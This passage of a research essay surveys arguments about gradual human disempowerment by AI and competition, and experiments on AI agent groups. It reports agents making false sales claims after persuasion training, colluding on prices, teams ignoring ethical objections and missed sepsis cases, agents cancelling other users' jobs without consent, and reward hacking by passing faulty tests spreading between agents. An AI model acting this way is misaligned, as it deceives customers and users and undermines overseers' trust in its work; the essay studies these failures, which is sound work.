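
The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that companies and AI systems are alike, since both may pursue a target while ignoring the rest of what people value. Facebook's employees all know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on it. But he thought it strange to use the similarity as evidence that AI is safe. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody thinks this shows that fusion power is impossible.

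Alexander also distrusted the psychological explanation, because anyone can find a resemblance between a person and what that person fears. As an example, he made up a theory that Einstein believed in black holes because star physicists suck up university funding. He had also known people in psychiatry who decided that a woman who said her husband hated their children was projecting her own feelings, and who then learned that the husband was abusing the children. Alexander traced the fear of AI to Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rather than to Silicon Valley, but it is much older, since Butler expressed it in a letter in 1863.

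Chiang could answer that Butler lived under capitalism too, and that competition between owners was the main force in his story. He could also say that Alexander passed over the argument about the genie and the mathematician, which doesn't depend on anybody's psychology. If every kind of superintelligence is equally likely, there is no particular reason to expect a ruthless one. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, since even the mathematician could prove more theorems with more computers. Thorstad objects that wanting more computers is very different from being willing to disempower humanity to get them. Whether Chiang is right about AI depends on this disagreement, and knowing more about Musk's character would do little to resolve it.

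Chiang's description of the industry may even strengthen the case for worry. If the people building AI can't see moderation as a virtue, they are likely to release systems before they understand them, which makes T2 and T4 more plausible.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

The origin of a belief matters when the belief is used as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is very dangerous, and then learn that an executive who knows the technology is afraid of it. If he had an 80 per cent chance of being afraid if the danger were real and a 40 per cent chance if it weren't, your estimate should rise to about 18 per cent. But if Chiang is right, and the executive's own business habits would give him an 80 per cent chance of being afraid in either case, his fear is not evidence of either danger or safety, and your estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

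An argument's origins matter much less when others can check it. Wiener's bottle factory would go bankrupt for the same reasons whatever his motive for inventing it. Arguments about AI risk usually combine checkable reasoning with personal judgement. Readers can inspect Carlsmith's premises, but the probabilities he assigns to them depend on his judgement, which the culture he works in could have affected. It would be reasonable to give such probabilities less weight if they came only from people who had read the same books and worked in the same few places.

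The same test applies to people who dismiss the risk. A company may prefer to believe its product is safe, and a critic of capitalism may prefer to believe that capitalism is the real danger. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper about how the public discusses risk, notes that the *Washington Post* had described extinction from AI as a hypothetical risk that came from "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". An origin at the fringes is a reason to check the thought experiments carefully before accepting or dismissing them.

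### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Maly wrote about "the devil we fear, vs the one we face", and many critics think focusing on the first takes attention away from the second. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Farrell and colleagues similarly say talk of superintelligent agents "actively distracts" from real problems. If they are right, people should talk about extinction less, though it could still be a real danger.

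Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, or to a control group that read none. Participants then rated several possible effects of AI on measures including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years and how much they would matter.

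Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study, the headlines also made people rate AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from such harms. The rise in the third study was 0.12 points, which could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they tested.

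One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same adjustment. The larger third study found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could also be due to chance. In that study, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

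The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about present harms. They can't show what years of such headlines would do, or how the headlines affect people who control budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the results leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Campaigners have found it hard to keep the public interested in extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about it have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

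*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is the best available review of the political version of the argument that existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. It splits the argument into separate claims, including one that talk of existential risk leads politicians to legislate for future AI instead of present AI. It finds these claims largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside attention to existential risk. Attention to present harms might still have grown faster without the competition. Any distraction is more likely to show up in grants than in surveys, because a research funder with a fixed budget has to choose between the two subjects, while a public debate can expand to include both.

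## How do present arguments get from impersonal systems to human loss of control?

The comparison between companies and AI works only if a company is an agent. Between 2014 and 2025, several writers on AI developed an argument that doesn't depend on this, because it concerns what companies, governments and people do to one another when they compete. On this view, people could lose control without any machine or company trying to take it.

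### Competition that nobody wants

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" is named after an ancient god to whom parents reportedly sacrificed their children. In Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, Moloch stands for a civilisation that destroys people. Alexander used the name for situations in which everyone gives up something they value to keep pace with their rivals, and nobody ends up ahead.

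One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others have the same incentive. Once they have all switched off their filters, they earn nothing again, and a farmer who switches his back on by himself loses $299 a month.

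Marx's mill owners were in much the same position. Alexander also listed what has so far stopped competition from destroying everything else that people value: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers, workers and voters, and co-operation through laws and customs. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia may be struggling to survive, but it still has to grow coffee that Americans will drink and pay wages that Ethiopians will accept. If somebody invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, competition no longer benefits the pickers. Alexander expected technology to weaken all these restraints eventually. His remedy was a superintelligent AI that shared human values and was powerful enough to end the competition. That kind of machine would also be the most dangerous if it turned out to have the wrong values.

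*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that making them only 95 per cent selfish would allow much more optimism. In the lake example, a farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farmers $1 each. If he values their money a twentieth as much as his own, their loss counts as about $50 to him, so he still switches it off. To keep it on, he would have to value their money about 30 per cent as much as his own. If the filter cost only $40, a twentieth would be enough. A little goodwill can therefore stop people from doing great harm for a small gain, but it is less effective when the gain is large.

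Competition can also reward co-operation. A lake whose farmers fine anyone without a filter will draw investment away from a lake where nobody makes money. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, uses an equation from evolutionary biology to separate competition within groups, which may favour selfishness, from competition between groups, which often favours co-operation. Rules can change the balance between the two. This is a good reason to doubt that competition must ruin everything, but it protects people only if groups do better by including them, and a company may succeed by replacing its staff with machines that co-operate well with each other.

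### Getting what people can measure

People usually restrain competitors with rules and targets. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gave a reason to expect these to stop working. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so he expected it to make society much better at pursuing easily measured goals than other goals. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try hundreds of messages and keep whichever works, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would be good for the country can't use trial and error, because there is no quick result to count.

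A police force that wants fewer reported crimes can prevent burglaries or discourage victims from reporting them. A system that searches through a huge number of strategies is likely to find many more ways to discourage reporting. Investors may own shares in very profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

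This resembles Wiener's bottle factory, except that the owner cannot see the bottles. Christiano expected people to notice such failures at first and choose better measures. Eventually, correcting the measures would become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would hand the task to systems that also pursued something measurable. He thought well-informed people might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong, since most people would be getting richer for a while. That is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to test, because well-informed people already disagree about whether society is well run.

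The second half of Christiano's essay is closer to the takeover argument. Training might produce systems that seek influence, and they would do well in training because good results would gain them influence. He didn't know how often this would happen. He imagined many such systems behaving usefully until a war or natural disaster left people unable to recover if the systems all failed at once.

### Production that nobody directs

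*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which competition between companies leads to human loss of control, without any conspiracy or betrayal by machines. Companies buy software that helps their managers, and soon the software can manage the staff by itself. Companies that let it do so make decisions faster, so their rivals copy them. Automated firms in mining, construction and robotics begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They sell people wonderful goods at very low prices, so nobody can prove in court that they are doing harm. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies' goods to survive. The machines eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

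Critch then retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers. In a third version, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and the others relax their rules to keep up. Every version ends the same way, and he compared the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who leads, even if one of them wanders off for a minute. If he is right, correcting or closing one company would achieve little, because another would take over its role. Wiener gave Walter Reuther the same reason for thinking that his own refusal to advise a corporation would make little difference.

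The three endings agree because Critch wrote them that way, so they illustrate the idea without providing evidence for it. Readers also asked why the companies would destroy the oxygen if their AI systems did what shareholders wanted. Critch answered that each board would find its regular meetings with its automated chief executive too slow, and would tell the system to stop consulting the board. Small departures from what the board wanted would then compound. If each of a thousand decisions preserved 99.9 per cent of what the owners cared about, only 37 per cent would be left. This assumes that nobody corrects the departures along the way.

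Serving people may slow a company's growth much less than consulting them does. Suppose a company that reinvests all its profits grows by 10 per cent a year. A rival that starts at the same size but gives 1 per cent of its profits to human owners grows by 9.9 per cent, and after fifty years it is less than 5 per cent smaller. If waiting for human approval halves the rival's growth instead, after fifty years it is only a tenth of the first company's size. Competition therefore threatens human decision-making more than human incomes, at least while somebody still wants to pay those incomes.

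### Work, attention and consent

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues extended this reasoning from companies to the economy, culture and government. They argue that all three have served people partly because none of them could run without people.

In the economy, people matter as workers and as customers. American households account for about 70 per cent of spending, and most of them can spend because they earn wages. If AI does the work, people have less money to spend and so less influence over what companies produce. This loss may begin before AI takes over the work, because firms and families have less reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to replace. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might live well but have little say in the economy, or they might be unable to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The second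 is harder to explain, since those businesses would need a reason to spend their money on something other than what their owners want.

Ideas have needed people to believe them and pass them on, so ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to die out, though often after doing terrible harm. AI systems can now write and recommend content, and they could increasingly become an audience too, so an idea might spread without being good for any human community. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged from Microsoft's chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. The example is weaker than it looks, because Sydney spread largely through people who found it fascinating.

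Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights, and it meant that soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could eventually provide the revenue, run the offices and put down protests. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI to draft laws and explain them.

Each loss makes the others harder to repair. When competition prevented the Staffordshire potters from limiting children's hours, they could turn to Parliament. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which parliament itself faces competition from countries that automate faster, while rich AI companies lobby it and its voters get their news from AI. This claim is the most important addition to the earlier arguments, because an impersonal system is much less dangerous if another institution can control it. It also has the least evidence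 behind it. Journalists and courts stopped Robodebt, and nobody knows how much of their ability to stop such systems would survive.

### Why the warning might come late

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the economic part of their argument with a simple model based on Korinek and Suh's work. In it, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last of these tasks is automated.

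For example, suppose every product requires 100 different tasks, and each of 400 workers can do one task a day. A machine can also do one task a day, but only if people have already automated that kind of task.

| Tasks only people can do | Machines available | Products made per day | Workers needed for those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 5 | 400 |
| 40 | 600 | 10 | 400 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 20 | 400 |
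| 10 | 2,700 | 30 | 300 |

In the first three rows, people are the bottleneck. Each worker contributes to more and more products, so employers can pay more. In the last row, there aren't enough machines to keep everybody busy on the ten remaining tasks. The 100 spare workers can do the automated tasks instead, but only for what a machine would cost. Their competition pulls down everybody else's pay, even though output is still rising.

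The model assumes that the share of human tasks reaches zero, so it can't show that this will happen. It does show that good wages would be poor evidence that people's economic position was safe. Voters who waited for wages to fall before acting might have little time left before nobody needed their work.

### Do governments neglect people they don't need?

Drago and Laine (2025) named *The Intelligence Curse* after the resource curse, the tendency of oil and minerals to leave a country's people worse off. They expect governments and companies to stop investing in ordinary people once wealth no longer comes from their work. Governments that live on oil are the nearest test of this prediction. In an essay with the same title, Drago describes the incentives that would be lost. A government builds schools because educated people earn more and pay more tax, and a company offers family leave because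 it attracts better employees.

Oil can weaken this connection in two ways. A government that doesn't need to tax people gives them less reason to demand a say in return, and it can use the oil money to buy some people's loyalty and repress the others. Equatorial Guinea fits this description well. The president's small circle controls this money, and most people remain extremely poor. Infant mortality fell from 263 per thousand births in 1971 to 109 in 2010, but was still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89.

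By 2010, Oman's infant mortality was far below the Middle Eastern average of 32 per 1,000 births, though its sultan was no more answerable to voters than Equatorial Guinea's president. This was probably because Oman's rulers had faced a mass rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and generous welfare made another less likely. This supports the idea that governments look after people who can hurt them. It also means that oil states test only half of the argument, since oil supplies only revenue, while AI might also supply the police and soldiers.

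Norway, the best-known counterexample, had been a stable democracy for decades when Phillips Petroleum struck oil there in 1969. Its oil fund now holds about $2 trillion, or $340,000 for each Norwegian, according to Bloomberg's *Can a Country Be Too Rich?* (2025). A controversial book argues that this wealth is making the country bloated and unproductive, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that the government neglects people. Drago lists Norway alongside Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as a rentier state, meaning one that lives mostly on income from resources, and if that classification is right, Norway counts against his prediction.

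Havro and Santiso (2011), in *Benefiting the Resource Rich*, add Chile as another success, and World Politics Review's *The Norway Model for Exorcising the Resource Curse* suggests that countries may already have found the cure. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, rejects the claim that growing oil and gas production necessarily crowds out manufacturing, citing the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway. But the loss of manufacturing is a different part of the curse, since a country could keep its factories and still have a government that ignored its people.

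Norway can't settle the question either, because Norwegians still do most of the country's work and pay a large part of its taxes. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. The objection is fair, and it weakens the optimistic reading of Norway as much as the pessimistic reading of the Congo.

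Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work but receive a large share of public spending, partly because they vote and partly because workers expect to grow old. The migrant workers who build the cities of the Gulf are indispensable but have almost no political influence, as Weber said of slaves in some earlier economies. Being needed is therefore not enough to give people influence, and not always necessary for it. It probably helps most when people can collectively refuse to work. Oil states suggest that existing rights can survive for decades after a government finds another source of money, but they can't show whether those rights would survive if the government no longer needed soldiers.

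### Shares, votes and advocates

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people without jobs might live comfortably on what they owned, but cite Beren Millidge's argument that their property wouldn't preserve their power. The English landed aristocracy owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began, then lost its power to entrepreneurs. Suppose a family owns a tenth of a country's wealth, and its property grows by 2 per cent a year while everything else grows by 5. After fifty years the family is nearly three times as rich, but its share of the country's wealth has fallen to about 2.5 per cent.

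A modern shareholder can avoid some of this by buying a small part of every company, which a duke with ten thousand acres couldn't do. The aristocracy also lost its power to other people, so its decline doesn't show that humanity as a whole would lose power. Ownership is a much weaker answer for the many people who own almost nothing.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing the money with everyone would only shift the problem, because people would then depend on the government for payments instead of the government depending on them for taxes. Irwin, Wu and Barez conclude in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Norway's experience suggests they may be right about the timing, since its voters already had power over the government when the oil money arrived.

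Another answer is to give everybody an AI advocate that understands their interests and can negotiate as fast as any company. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend research on this. Advocates would make people easier to consult, and competition puts the most pressure on human control where consulting people is difficult. But an advocate can't create bargaining power, just as even a brilliant lawyer can do little for a client who has no rights to enforce and nothing to offer. Advocates would be most useful if people still had votes or property. They would also have to be loyal, which requires solving much of the ordinary alignment problem.

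### Does the argument need misaligned AI after all?

If every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, the owners would still be in control, perhaps as a small group ruling everybody else. That is a serious danger, but it is a familiar kind of tyranny.

The owners could instead be trapped like the fish farmers, each wanting to slow down but unable to do so without falling behind. But the farmers are trapped because they can't make and enforce an agreement, and highly capable AI systems that shared their owners' aims should be good at helping with that. Critch thinks such bargaining is likely to fail unless researchers make a great deal of progress on it. This seems reasonable for rival countries that can't check what the other is building. It is harder to believe when failing to agree would use up the oxygen that the owners also need. Aligned AI could plausibly leave most people with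 little influence, but human extinction seems to require that a good deal of AI is at least partly misaligned.

The same LessWrong commenter questions the timing. A world of mass unemployment in which people are otherwise safe seems to require AI to stop improving after it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous in other ways. If that is unlikely, an abrupt takeover might come before gradual disempowerment had gone very far. The two could also combine, because even a partial handover of power stations and police to AI would make a takeover harder to resist.

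### Can prices keep AI in check?

Alexander and Critch both expect competition to make things worse. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pinter (2026) shows how competition might instead restrain misaligned AI, and where this restraint could fail.

In his model, each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent divides it between pursuing the firm's profit and pursuing a score that the owner doesn't value, such as one for passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Owners know about this but can't prevent it.

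Suppose that total output is the square root of the number of workers multiplied by the units of useful AI work, and that workers receive half of it. With 100 workers and 100 units, output is 100 and wages total 50. If agents divert 36 units to gaming tests, output falls to 80 and wages to 40. Useful AI work is now scarcer, and the workers who use it are cheaper to hire. An extra unit of it adds 0.625 to output instead of 0.5, so each agent's incentive to do its job rises by 25 per cent. Diversion by some agents therefore discourages further diversion by others, but only after it has made people poorer.

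The restraint weakens if diversion also endangers everyone. If diversion creates a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys all output, the expected value of the extra unit falls back to 0.5, and at 40 per cent it is only 0.375. The disaster doesn't reduce the agent's test score, so useful work becomes less attractive. The economy may then have two stable outcomes. If agents expect little diversion, the risk stays low and useful work remains more attractive. If they expect a lot, the risk is high and each has more reason to divert as well. Firms may also build too much AI, since none of them takes full account of the danger to the others.

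Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values for the economic model, and their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion "for now". This is weak evidence, because the AI models were guessing. The mechanism is more useful, because it shows that misaligned agents in a market need not get steadily worse, provided they care about their firm's success and the harm they do falls mostly on that firm. The mechanism also relies partly on human wages, which would matter less and less in an economy like Critch's production web. The restraint from wages would disappear along with the workers, though changes in the prices of goods could still restrain AI.

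### What is new since Marx, Weber and Butler

Much of this argument is old. Marx explained how competition compels owners regardless of their preferences, and Weber explained how people come to depend on an organisation that they can't easily replace. Butler predicted that people would surrender gradually and comfortably in return for cheaper goods, much as they do in Critch's production web.

None of the three expected people to become unnecessary while the system kept running. The factory owner needed workers, the ministry needed clerks, and even Butler's machines needed stokers. However badly people were treated, they could strike, resign or disobey. The gradual disempowerment argument is mainly about people losing that power. Christiano's contribution is also largely new, because an official who games a target knows he is doing it and might confess, whereas an AI system may learn to game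 one without anybody knowing.

Marx came closest to the newer idea in his notes of 1858, where he imagined machinery and science producing most wealth with very little labour. He thought an economy based on wages and exchange would then break down, leaving people free to use their time as they liked. Like the committee behind "The Triple Revolution", he assumed that goods must ultimately be sold to people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, because automated companies could go on buying energy, machines and computing power from one another. Companies already buy a great deal from each other, but largely to sell something to people or to make money for their human owners. The newer argument holds only if AI-run companies keep growing after both reasons have become unimportant, which is easier to imagine if the AI systems running them want something for themselves.

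## Do groups of AI agents fail in the ways that markets and bureaucracies do?

Marx's mill owner keeps expanding because he might otherwise be ruined, and Weber's official carries out orders he dislikes because he has no other income. An AI agent has no business or salary to lose. If groups of agents still mislead customers to beat a rival, or leave a problem for someone else, then greed and fear for one's job can't fully explain such failures. Researchers can also run the same group of agents many times and change one thing, such as a sentence in the instructions, which they can't do with a government agency such as the Dutch tax administration.

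The test isn't clean, because most of these agents are language models trained on human writing, which includes a great deal about salesmen, cartels and offices. An agent that behaves like a bad official may have learned to do so from descriptions of bad officials.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to win people over. The models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, statements for congressional candidates and posts about news stories. Another model simulated an audience of twenty people, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou trained the two writing models on the versions that most of the audience preferred.

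El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, but training usually made them less so. After training, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. El and Zou made twenty before-and-after comparisons, covering two models, two training methods and five kinds of bad behaviour, and the behaviour got worse in eighteen. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189 per cent, but only from 1.7 per cent of posts to 4.8. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose only from 2.3 per cent to at most 2.6, and disinformation in its posts fell. The gains in popularity were also modest. People who judged 925 comparisons preferred the trained Llama's pitches 56 per cent of the time.

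This experiment is better evidence about easily measured goals, which worried Christiano, than about competition. The training rewarded whatever the audience liked, and a monopolist who wanted more sales could train a model the same way. A rival matters because it gives a seller a reason to carry on after noticing the false claims, and no seller in the experiment had to decide whether to do so.

### Keeping prices high

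Pricing experiments come closer to a real market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents couldn't message each other, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

Prices settled above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. When the instructions just stressed profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. Prices were lower when the instructions pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The researchers also replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and those agents then charged more. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes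 a similar game with three to eight sellers. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one matched each other's public prices to the penny.

However, these agents may not be running a cartel. A cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts the others. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested for such punishment by copying a market partway through a run, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's next moves with those in the original. Only one of the nine untrained language-model agents in the pricing game punished the cut. High prices came mostly from crude rules that ignored the market. The size of the numbers also influenced some agents, whose prices moved relative to the competitive level when Tran and Yu multiplied the currency by ten.

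Customers pay too much in either case, but the second problem looks easier to fix. In the experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a plain instruction not to collude brought prices down almost to cost, and pairing different kinds of agents also lowered them. But a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to give that instruction. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports that agents learn to charge more when they keep meeting the same rival, which is common on a platform with few sellers.

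High prices are also a problem for the argument that competition compels everyone. Alexander's fish farmers ruin their lake because none of them can gain by holding back, but these sellers avoid undercutting each other without making an agreement, which helps the firms and hurts their customers. Two sellers can do this much more easily than a thousand fish farmers can, but it suggests that agents might sometimes escape a destructive race and leave people no better off.

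### Leaving it to somebody else

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on two software tasks and ten consulting jobs. The consulting jobs were based on cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. One job, based on allegations that Countrywide Financial had increased its profits through discriminatory lending, was to make a regional bank more profitable.

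Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote proposals that were better for business and less ethical than a single agent's. Single agents refused more often, but most of the difference remained after the researchers left out the refusals. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended not to consider ethics at all. When other agents objected by email, their teammates ignored the objections and later stopped writing to the agents who had raised them.

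*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause and a remedy. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. This was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 of them needed to reach 95 per cent would cost an average of $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

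In one study, each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending popular news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't tell how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different task.

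The programmers in the sepsis teams each wrote one part and often never ran the whole program on patient records. When they noticed missed cases, they were more likely than a single agent to explain them away or leave them to a colleague. Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped. The best results came from making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anybody's code, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

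| Arrangement in the sepsis task | Extra cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Extra cases after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with written safety requirements | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both | 32 points | 12 points |

The last column compares runs that were alike in whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Most of the single agent's advantage disappears in this comparison, so these three steps probably account for most of it. The written requirements worked differently, apparently by making every programmer more cautious.

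Arendt's rule by nobody doesn't require officials who fear dismissal, since none of these programming agents did. Each agent kept to its assigned part, which people usually want, because an agent that rewrites other agents' work without being asked can also be dangerous. The evidence is weaker for the news task, where the same three steps consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models, and they treated a single agent's choice as the right one, though a hospital that had to keep to its budget might disagree.

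### Sharing without a price

The agents in those teams had a common employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a scarce resource. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings (a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes and group bookings) and tested up to five models in each. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that acted for every user.

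With the computing budget, agents running on Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30 per cent of the best achievable total, compared with 64 per cent for the coordinator and 7 per cent for agents that couldn't exchange messages. Larger groups were more passive. With Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of the agents in groups of four did anything at all, compared with 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher.

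The coordinator received every request directly, so it did not have to collect scattered local knowledge, which Hayek thought was the planner's main difficulty. The separate agents had no prices, so nothing made an agent with an unimportant job pay for using up the budget. This setup resembles Alexander's lake more than Hayek's market for tin, so the result doesn't show that planning works better than markets, and it leaves open how well agents would share a resource they had to buy.

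Different remedies worked in different settings. For the computing budget, results improved with a leader, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. In groups of four and eight, a leader told to rank jobs by value outperformed the coordinator. A leader barely helped with group bookings, where the problem was that agents placed orders before reading their messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings and blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages, Opus 5 honoured the overlooked request in 73 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without that block. At the clinic, where agents tended to offer urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the coordinator.

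Some failures happened because the agents were so alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sent 2.4 million job requests to a shared queue, and the system accepted 117. In another, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work the same name. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine that crowded onto one option when they could have completed eight jobs between them. With one model, giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6 jobs to 7.25, whereas giving them all the same number lowered it to about 5. People also rush to make the same choice, as in a bank run, but usually because they are watching each other. Copies of one model can do this without any contact, so an economy that relied on a few models might be less stable than one run by people with the same faults.

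### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on one OpenAI model. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which a correct program would fail. Their instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to pass the faulty test. Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated.

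Agents working in teams could read a record of their colleagues' submissions. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also shows agents how to cheat. The second explanation fits the reviewer experiment better, because a rejected cheat still contains working code.

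Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, each with one agent planted to cheat in every round. Agents could see the work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Cheating among the agents that were not planted rose from 11 to 30 per cent in the three rounds after it first appeared, or to 12 per cent if honest agents posted warnings. In the smaller teams, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat after a warning, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted.

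The habit didn't always last. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. It lasted longer in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), where pairs of agents had to check each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, and earned a reward for approving it. They kept approving unchecked work after hearing that the reward had stopped. When Cahyono replaced one agent in a pair, the other still approved unchecked work. But once proper checking was possible, the agents immediately began rejecting faulty work. In an organisation, replacing staff or changing their bonuses alone would likewise have left the cause in place.

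### Are the agents copying people?

Q-learning programs learn nothing from human text. They begin with no knowledge of markets, try prices at random, and gradually keep the profitable ones. In earlier research that Fish and colleagues built on, such programs also learned to keep prices high, and Tran and Yu confirmed that the programs punish a rival that undercuts them. This failure, at least, can therefore arise from repeated competition alone. There is no comparable evidence that neglected responsibility or the spread of cheating can arise this way, and both could come partly from human writing or from training that rewards agents for following instructions and pleasing people.

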